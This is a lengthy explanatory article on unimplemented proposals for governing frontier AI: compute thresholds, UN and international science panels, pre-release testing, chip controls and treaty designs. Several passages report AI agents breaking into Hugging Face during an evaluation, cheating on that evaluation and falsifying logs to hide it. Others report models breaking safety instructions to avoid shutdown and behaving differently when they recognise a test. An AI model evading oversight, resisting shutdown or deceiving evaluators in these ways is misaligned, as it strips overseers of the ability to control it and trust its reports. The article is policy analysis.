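# Unimplemented proposals for governing advanced AI: scientific panels, pre-release testing, safety research and chip controls

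## The four families of proposals and how far a proposal can get

Proposals for governing advanced AI are plans for laws, public bodies and company duties that would reduce the risks of the most capable AI systems. The risks include these systems helping with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and acting outside their operators' control. Governments, researchers and AI companies have made many such proposals since 2023, but by December 2026 few were operating as first proposed. The main proposals fall into four families: scientific panels that assess the evidence, tests and audits of AI models, rules that direct money or computing power to safety research, and controls on the chips that AI developers need.

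### Frontier models and training compute

Most of these plans single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write, program and answer questions across many fields. A new dangerous ability will probably show up first in the strongest models, and few companies can build those. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on national and international institutions for AI, treats this small number as an advantage. These companies carry out frontier training runs once or twice a year, so a rule aimed at those runs leaves the rest of the industry alone. For that to stay true, the amount of computing that triggers the rule has to rise as computing gets cheaper.

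A law also needs something to measure, and nobody can measure how capable a model is before it exists. Lawmakers have mostly settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A developer can estimate it in advance with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. The six has a simple origin. For each token the model makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training procedure then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and that costs about four more. For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

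6 × (1 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is just above 10^26. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would begin to cover a developer at that threshold.

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and in practice reaches 40% of that. It performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run needs roughly 3.5 million chip-days, or 50,000 chips working for ten weeks. That many chips are hard to hide, which is a large part of why governments think they can regulate AI through its chips.

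The estimate is imperfect. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should count only the active parameters. The formula also omits later training by trial and error and the compute a finished model uses when it runs. In addition, better methods can achieve the same ability with less compute. Scholefield and colleagues (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, accept these limits and call a compute threshold only the best "initial filter". Under their plan, government institutes could add other measures to the threshold, and models above it would then undergo audits.

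Some bills set their thresholds in dollars instead. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill's two tests. Training must cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At $2 per chip-hour, the run worked out above would cost about $167 million and pass the training test; at $1, it would cost $83 million and fail. The revenue test has a more serious gap, because it leaves out any model a company has not yet sold. Two days before the bill's introduction in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.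 The break-in began during an internal evaluation, with a model OpenAI had not released.

### How the families depend on one another

A scientific assessment body reviews and summarises evidence for governments without making rules. The usual template is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) quotes its motto as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". If such a panel succeeds, governments share a view of which abilities are dangerous and how strong the evidence is. Pre-release testing applies that view to a particular model before its developer deploys it. Safety research supplies the tests and the remedies for models that fail them. Chip controls apply earlier than the other three, since they affect who can build a frontier model.

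AI agents are systems that carry out many steps without human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents behave in the real world. Older methods look at the end result, such as whether the agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. A law requiring safety tests for agents now would therefore depend on methods that researchers have not finished developing.

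Chip controls also depend on research. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals rely on mechanisms that do not yet exist in a good enough form, including chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Chip controls can also support testing. Belfield suggests that access to the latest AI chips could depend on joining the oversight scheme, which would give developers a reason to accept tests they might otherwise resist. Scientific panels can only assess what they have information about, and Maas and Villalobos report several researchers' concern that studies of digital technology often face data restrictions, which are much less of a problem in climate science. Rules on testing and disclosure would ease these restrictions.

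### Four families out of a larger field

Maas's *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from late 2023, is the broadest survey of the field. Maas estimates that it captures at best about 70% of the relevant work, and he lists proposals without ranking them. The new policies and institutions he lists include pauses on AI development, licensing, safety practices inside companies, control of chips and data, national agencies, international research centres, treaties and global regulators. A narrower companion review by Maas and Villalobos sorts 49 proposals for new international bodies into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building, coordination of policy, enforcement of standards, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits.

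*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) is much more detailed, sorting 831 separate measures from 13 documents into four categories: governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability. The measures are grouped by kind of action, not by whether anybody has tried to make them compulsory, which one needs to know to follow a proposal's progress.

Two criteria narrow these lists to a manageable size. A proposal must call for something new, such as a law, a public body or a committed budget, and it must bear on frontier models in particular. The first criterion excludes plans to extend existing competition, contract or human rights law to AI, and the second excludes public trusts for training data and campaigns against autonomous weapons. An internal company routine counts only if someone has proposed to require it or to open it to outside checks.

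The remaining proposals fall fairly well into four families. Proposals to build scientific consensus belong with scientific panels. Licensing, auditing and the enforcement of standards belong with pre-release testing, and joint research centres belong with funding for safety research. Chip controls include export controls (rules that certain goods, software or technology may leave a country only with a government licence) and most proposals to pause or cap training, since a cap is usually a limit on training compute. Several plans for an international agency could belong to any of three families, because the agency would assess evidence, inspect companies and monitor chips.

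Later work suggests that the grouping in Maas's review still holds, although the review is three years old and predates the bills now before Congress. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 combines a compute threshold with model audits and oversight of the chip supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, reviews much the same international plans and places them at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

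### Who can act

The US Congress can make any of these duties binding on American companies. It can also preempt state laws, which means overriding them with a federal law on the same subject. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and take over in January 2027 under a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says this divided government makes the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain. The outgoing Congress has unfinished business, including three chip bills. Party leaders had cleared them for the yearly defence bill, but they had not yet passed when Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* came out in early December.

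Two offices of the Commerce Department matter, and their powers are very different. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules on which chips may leave the country and grants or refuses export licences. Exporters must by law follow its rules and licensing decisions. The bureau also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. Jeffrey Kessler is in charge of export controls (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, 2026).

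The other office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has been renamed twice. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The department renamed it CAISI the following year and, according to SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows innovation policy, changed its priorities to make it industry's main point of contact in government. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards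 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its testing agreements use the older name.

In late November 2026, the mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page covered voluntary agreements and evaluations of demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, but included no power to demand a model or stop a release. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had only $10 million a year, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in which CAISI has a role. It had not made the framework public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what the companies had agreed to.

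Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluates frontier models and relies on companies' cooperation. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI.

US states have produced the most AI legislation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants federal law to replace state rules, counted 1,134 state bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, covering AI of every kind. The European Union's AI Act is a general statute that includes duties for developers of general-purpose models. The United Nations can convene governments and appoint experts, but has no authority over AI companies.

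AI companies hold the models, so an outside test before release needs either their consent or a law. In September 2026, leading developers signed commitments at the White House on internal evaluations, external audits and board oversight. The administration has not said how it will monitor the commitments, according to the Associated Press.

### The status scale

Five stages describe how far a proposal has got.

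| Stage | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Someone has published a plan or introduced a bill | The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| Voluntary | Companies or governments have agreed to act, and no law obliges them | CAISI's testing agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Enacted | A legislature has passed the measure and it has become law | Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law that Governor Ned Lamont signed in 2026 |
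| In force | The duty binds the people or companies it names | The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, since August 2025 |
| Enforced | An authority has acted against someone under the rule | The Commerce Department's addition of Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 |

A proposal counts as implemented only once it is in force, which is stricter than ordinary usage. People are most likely to object to this standard at the voluntary stage, because real work happens there. For example, NIST says that CAISI will evaluate models before deployment under the May 2026 agreements. Such pledges can be valuable, but proposals usually call for a duty that holds even when it becomes inconvenient. A company that has only made a promise can narrow an evaluator's access or withdraw, and a company that never signed has no obligation.

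After a law is signed, companies can lawfully carry on as before until its duties begin, and legislators can still amend or delay it in the meantime. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to issue its rules, so it would at first require nothing of developers. Connecticut's law counts as enacted from the governor's signature, regardless of when each of its duties begins.

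Enforcement is a separate stage because a binding rule can go unenforced for a long time. In 2024, US authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, on suspicion that it had smuggled restricted chips to China, which the company denies. The US added Megaspeed to the Entity List about two years later, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which also records entries for six other Southeast Asian companies.

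Not every proposal passes through the stages in order. An export rule can go from draft to force without a vote in Congress, and a voluntary scheme may never become law. A proposal's content can also change. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released an outline that would preserve state laws that are more protective. By the end of the month she had not published the full text, and, as Lau and colleagues note, her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes. Both versions are at the proposed stage, but a company or a state government would have quite different reasons to support each.

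## Scientific panels: how an assessment of AI is produced

Most proposals for a scientific assessment of AI copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. The IPCC reviews published studies on climate change and does no research of its own. Its authors judge how well the evidence supports each conclusion and state how confident they are in it. Any member country of the UN or the WMO can join, and under the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*, member governments make all major decisions in plenary sessions.

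### How the IPCC writes a report

Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments approve it. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists chooses among the nominees. The volume on physical science published in 2013 had 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors, according to a guide to the process by Hicks and Ward.

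IPCC authors write several drafts and send each one out for comment. For a special report on cities, now close to completion, the IPCC was due to finish choosing authors on 19 December 2024. Outside experts had eight weeks from October 2025 to comment on the first draft, and experts and governments had another eight weeks from May 2026 to comment on the second. Governments receive the final draft on 11 December 2026 and have until 5 February 2027 to comment on its summary. They meet to approve the report in March 2027, about 27 months after the date for choosing authors.

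Authors spend much of that time answering comments. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have properly considered each comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies. Under the rules in IPCC (2024), these editors take no part in the drafting.

Governments then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line and keep a sentence only if no delegation still objects to it. Authors attend the session and can resist changes that contradict the chapters. The chapters need only "acceptance", which IPCC (2018) defines as governments agreeing that a text is comprehensive, objective and balanced without having debated each line. The guide of IPBES, the equivalent panel for biodiversity, makes the same distinction.

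A full assessment consists of three large volumes and a synthesis, and takes far longer than a special report. The latest complete cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. The process is slow, but because governments approve every sentence of the summary, they find it hard to disown.

### From the 2023 proposals to a UN resolution

Several politicians and technology executives called for an AI version in 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, did so in September. In October, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, proposed a global expert panel. That same month, a group including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, proposed an "International Panel on AI Safety".

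These calls had two results. At the AI summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments commissioned a report on the state of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel under the UN. It also discussed an international AI agency, but did not recommend creating one yet.

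States accepted the recommendation the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. After further negotiations, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, through resolution A/RES/79/325. The resolution requires a yearly report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, and allows shorter thematic briefs. It limits the panel to non-military uses of AI and places no duty on any AI company. On the status scale, this proposal is in force because the panel must report and has begun to do so.

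### The UN panel

The UN panel has 40 individual members, unlike the IPCC, whose members are governments. Guterres selected them from more than 2,600 applicants, and in February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint them for three years. China, Russia and American allies in Europe voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the US delegation argued that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate.

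The members come from 37 countries, and no country has more than two. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised to take no instructions from any government. The co-chairs they elected are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Governments have no vote on the text. The UN secretariat organises meetings and supplies editors, who answer to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on matters of content. The panel states in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

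The panel also depends on donors. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies under assessment. The panel's July donor list names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private funder, the Omidyar Network Fund. Such ties give a government an easy reason to dismiss a finding it dislikes, even though they do not show that anyone altered the finding.

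#### The preliminary report of 1 July 2026

The members first met on 3 March 2026. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Like IPCC authors, they relied on existing research, and the report has nearly 400 references, ranging from journal articles to company web pages. Members did not have to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the panel had been deliberately cautious and had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

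The panel's central conclusion was that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people can measure or govern them. Its evidence on capabilities came largely from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The best models' score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, had risen from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. The panel also cited research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Test scores are an imperfect guide to useful ability, and the panel warned that a model may have memorised published answers during training.

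The panel concluded that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. It cited laboratory experiments in which models broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Its findings on the concentration of AI development rest on simpler evidence, mostly counts. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025.

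In other areas the evidence was mixed. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel drew no firm conclusion about jobs. It was equally unsure whether productivity gains on single tasks would add up to growth across an economy, and how much AI increases the danger of an engineered pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence about whether they work. Supporters and opponents of the proposals for tests, research funding and chip controls therefore have few results to cite.

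The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that the panel's *Preliminary Report* page lists for May 2027. In *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, The Indian Express expects the next report to be more comprehensive.

#### The thematic brief of 21 September 2026

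The panel's first brief examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, two months after OpenAI disclosed it. It drew on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and wider research. The brief mainly argues that as AI systems improve, they make fewer mistakes from lack of knowledge, but misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, becomes a worse problem because the system gets better at reaching that goal. The brief, quoted extensively in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, presents the incident as an example of misalignment because the agents cheated on an evaluation and went to great lengths to hide it.

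Bengio identified three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that permit it. He said that in this incident all three had occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory, and that misaligned goals had been observed in other cases too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it made no recommendations. According to its summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments to consider.

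Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has instead argued that recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The panel agreed that the companies had neglected basic cybersecurity, and weak isolation explains how the agents got out. To explain why they tried, the panel pointed to current training methods, which can reward a system for appearing to succeed. A single incident cannot establish how often this happens. Evidence from other developers' training runs would help, but the panel has no right to demand it.

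### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit. The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published an interim edition in May 2024, six months after the summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris AI summit, according to DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The second appeared in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each full edition.

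The 2025 edition sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and found that experts disagreed sharply about several of them, including loss of control. The 2026 edition included more from the companies' own tests, and reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* (2026) summarises a session in which Bengio was asked what had changed between the editions. He singled out the rapid rise of agents that can work for long periods, use credentials and access the internet.

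| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A commission from the governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit, covering the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | A General Assembly resolution, covering the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Speed | Interim report in six months; full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates between them | Preliminary report within four months of the first meeting; one brief two months after the incident it covers; annual reports |
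| Role of governments | They nominate advisers who comment on drafts; the chair has ultimate responsibility | They appoint the members and set the scope; they do not approve findings |
| Access to company data | No right of access; a synthesis of existing research, including what companies publish | No right of access; published research, company disclosures and outside investigations |

The table's entry on the chair's responsibility comes from the interim edition, DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Neither body uses the line-by-line approval that slows the IPCC and gives its summaries their political weight.

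### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the main difficulty their readers face. Governments that act before the evidence about AI is clear may adopt a rule that turns out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for clear evidence, the damage may already have happened.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a danger is real with probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and prevents the whole loss if governments take it now. If they wait, they will pay for the precaution only if the danger proves real, but by then it will be too late to prevent a share s of the loss. Acting now costs C, and waiting costs p × (C + s × L) on average. Acting now is therefore cheaper when:

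(1 − p) × C < p × s × L

Suppose a danger has a 5% probability and would cause a loss of $200 billion, and a precaution against it costs $1 billion. The left side is then $0.95 billion. If waiting makes 20% of the loss unavoidable, the right side is $2 billion and governments should act now. If waiting makes only 5% unavoidable, the right side is $0.5 billion and they should wait. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the precaution works. A scientific panel can help through better research, which narrows the range of plausible values for the probability p, and through faster reporting, which reduces s, the share of the loss that waiting makes unavoidable.

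The UN panel gave several reasons why evidence on AI arrives late. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Benchmarks stop being informative once every strong model scores close to 100%. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. The problem is acute in biology. The panel found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a dangerous agent, but the size of the risk is still poorly understood, and the most conclusive evidence of it would be an attack.

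The formula does not justify a precaution against every disaster that people can imagine but have no evidence for yet, because an expensive precaution against a very unlikely danger fails its test. But in practice nobody can agree on p, so a government can choose a number that supports what it already wanted to do. Measures that cost little and produce evidence are easier to defend. The UN panel called the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and its suggestions included incident reports and monitoring of models after release.

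### Whether consensus makes a panel too slow or too timid

The IPCC's record gives critics good reason to expect delay. In late 2025 its member governments again failed to agree on a timetable for their next reports. Many wanted the reports in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to study the drafts, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which covers environmental negotiations. If an AI assessment took 27 months, most users would have stopped using the models it described by the time it came out.

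The UN panel has largely answered this objection by leaving out the slowest stage, consensus among governments, which takes years. Consensus among its 40 scientists took months. Working this quickly meant leaving wider consultation with outside experts until after the preliminary report was out, and publishing the September brief as an "advance unedited version". The panel could therefore miss errors that two rounds of IPCC review would probably catch.

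Lack of access can also cause delay, and writing faster does not fix that. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents were already evading network restrictions. The panel was then finishing a report that described models breaking safety instructions to avoid shutdown as a laboratory finding, and it learned about the real-world case at the same time as everyone else.

Another worry is that governments will dilute a panel's findings. *Politics of approval*, a Cambridge University Press chapter on the IPCC, describes how governments influence IPCC texts at every stage, from the election of the bureau and the approval of the outline to the choice of authors and the final session. Governments sometimes receive the final summary only a day or an hour before that session begins. The usual reply is that governments do not negotiate the report's underlying chapters line by line, so readers can compare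 the summary with them.

Governments cannot weaken the UN panel's wording, but the panel's own demand for broad consensus can still keep out a warning that a well-informed minority believes. Warnings about unlikely disasters are most at risk of being left out, because experts disagree about them most. In the 2026 documents, the panel's caution shows more in the absence of probabilities and recommendations than in the wording. In the press release for the September brief, the panel declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a stronger claim than its evidence from one incident can easily support. A government can learn from the brief that loss of control is possible, but gets little help in deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

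Governments can also ignore a text more easily if they had no say in it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel loses authority unless it balances scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The UN panel has broad support among states, but not from the US government, which has jurisdiction over most frontier developers. The lack of US support probably limits the panel's influence more than any softening of its language.

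### Whether two panels are one too many

The two bodies have the same chair, review much of the same research and describe the same dilemma. They also compete for the attention of a small number of specialists and officials.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel serve different purposes. The report covers general-purpose AI in technical depth, which suits a ministry that has its own experts. The UN panel also covers jobs, human rights, children and languages, and countries outside the AI summits had a say in choosing its members. Its co-chairs described the preliminary report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. The UN assessment may be the only one that a country with no AI institute helps produce.

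This defence is reasonable for the broader subjects. It is weaker for loss of control and dangerous capabilities, where both bodies summarise the same few studies, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation. A formal division of work would help, with the safety report covering the technical evidence and the UN panel concentrating on effects across countries.

It would not give either panel new information about unreleased models. In October 2026 about 400 researchers, including Bengio, asked for an international body that would set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Such a register would give both panels evidence that they now receive only when a company decides to publish it.

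## International bodies with access and authority

Neither scientific panel can open an inquiry into an incident, turn a finding into a rule, or require an AI company to hand over unpublished data. Researchers and some officials have proposed international bodies that could. They usually cite nuclear inspections, air accident investigations and the treaty that protects the ozone layer as precedents. The European Union can enforce its own AI Act, but in December 2026 no worldwide body had any of these powers over AI companies.

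### Access: inspections on the nuclear model

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the most advanced AI projects would probably need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could inspect systems and require audits. The following month, António Guterres said he favoured the idea.

The IAEA's inspections rest mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept them. Each country declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then measure the stock, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal undeclared work. For each plant they calculate a balance:

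material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 110 kg and ends with 507 kg has 3 kg unaccounted for. Measurement error may explain a gap of that size. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that someone could make a bomb from about 8 kg. If its inspectors cannot resolve a serious discrepancy, the agency's 35-country board can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

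Some of this would carry over to AI. Frontier training takes place in large data centres that inspectors could visit, and a treaty could oblige companies to let them test unreleased models. The balance does not work for models, because a thief can copy one and leave the original in place, so no loss appears in the stock. Inspectors could count chips instead, but to find out what the chips computed, they would also need a company's logs and access to the model, which may contain trade secrets or serve military purposes.

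The political difference is larger. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an AI agency would have to begin with countries that the nuclear treaty largely exempts. Inspectors also cannot enter a site without the government's consent. In 1993 the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium declaration and asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The inspections had given other governments years of warning, but those governments still had to decide how to respond.

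### Investigation: the air accident model

METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, but it had no legal power to demand OpenAI's records. *International AI Institutions* describes an early proposal for a Global AI Observatory, which would keep a standardised database of incidents and a registry of the most important AI systems. Such a database would contain only what people reported, without the further evidence an investigator could collect.

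Aviation has a working system for investigating accidents across borders, under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil flight. The country where an aircraft crashes must open an investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may send representatives, and any government must supply relevant information on request. Investigators recover the flight recorders, establish the cause and recommend changes. The purpose is to prevent future accidents, and the rules keep the investigation separate from proceedings about blame so that witnesses speak more freely. The recommendations are not binding, but national regulators can turn them into orders that ground a whole fleet.

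In aviation, national agencies normally carry out the investigations, under rules maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. A similar arrangement for AI would need a treaty and competent national agencies, but no world inspectorate. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Under rules like aviation's, Australia would lead that investigation, and the United States would have to share what it knew about the model.

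If the developer has kept the model and its logs, investigators can easily rerun parts of an AI incident, which they cannot do with the wreckage of a plane. But an AI incident is easier to miss than a plane crash, because it may be visible only in a company's own records. Those records can also be false. The agents that entered Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so a flight recorder for AI would have to be kept where the system cannot alter it, and a regulator would have to require it before an incident. Annex 13 also sets a target of twelve months for the final report, by which time a developer may have replaced the model.

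### Binding decisions: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Three panels, on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost, report to the member countries at least every four years. The members must review their controls in light of these reports, and can tighten the controls in two ways. An amendment can add a new chemical, and binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment speeds up the cuts for a chemical already on the list, and binds every member six months after formal notice, with no new ratification. If the members can't reach consensus on an adjustment, they can pass it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries.

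This is how the treaty became much stricter than its founders could first agree on. In 1987 they promised to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they changed the target to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries moved their deadline up to 1996.

An AI treaty could revise its compute threshold through adjustments, but these may be too slow. One draft treaty reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* has members meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while other researchers want a revision every couple of months. With a yearly meeting and six months' notice, an outdated threshold could stay in force for up to 18 months, so a technical body would probably need its own power to change it.

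The ozone panels also had an easier problem. Scientists can measure chlorofluorocarbons in the air. In 2018 they detected new emissions of a banned one, and later work traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. A secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, although it uses a great deal of electricity. Manufacturers could switch to other chemicals at a bearable cost, but a developer whose model is found to be dangerous may have no safe model of equal ability to switch to.

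The protocol restricts trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside it, which gives them a reason to join. This may be the feature most transferable to AI. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The organisation could check a country's regulator without seeing any models, so governments might find it less intrusive than an IAEA for AI. It would have much less leverage if the United States or China stayed out, because other countries depend on their chips and models.

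### Which institution would hold the powers

Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divided the work among four bodies:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, to build expert consensus on risks and opportunities
- an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, to set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to widen access to advanced AI
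- an AI Safety Project, to carry out joint safety research

The UN panel now does much of the work proposed for the commission. Ho and colleagues foresaw that the commission would struggle to study risks that had not yet appeared and that governments might politicise it. The governance organisation is the only one of the four proposed bodies with anything close to authority, and they treated even monitoring as a possibility for later.

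Maas and Villalobos describe seven models for an international body in their 2023 review, *International AI Institutions*. Two of them, enforcement of standards and emergency response, come closest to the missing powers. They ask whether AI might need a body that combines models, since the IAEA both inspects its members and helps them use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. A country that benefits from membership has a reason to tolerate inspectors. They also warn that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations underestimate how much diplomacy has changed. Governments increasingly extend bodies they already have, and the United States in particular has turned from treaties to nonbinding agreements. Events since 2023 have mostly supported this view.

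### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues published the most complete recent design in 2025, a treaty that would cover civilian and military models. It is "conditional" because development above a threshold could continue unless the risks proved unacceptable.

1. **Threshold.** AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test frontier models, set a limit on training compute and revise it. Earlier proposals put the limit anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and Scholefield and colleagues leave the number open.
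2. **Model audits.** A developer above the threshold lets an institute or another public body examine the model's inner workings, at intervals during development.
3. **Company audits.** Accredited private auditors check how well the developer protects the model from theft and manages risk.
4. **Verification.** Cloud companies report how much computing their customers use, authorities trace chip sales, and inspectors visit sites routinely or on suspicion.
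5. **Decision.** The institutes must be convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk. If they are not, the governments that signed the treaty make the developer pause.

Unlike several rival plans, the treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory.

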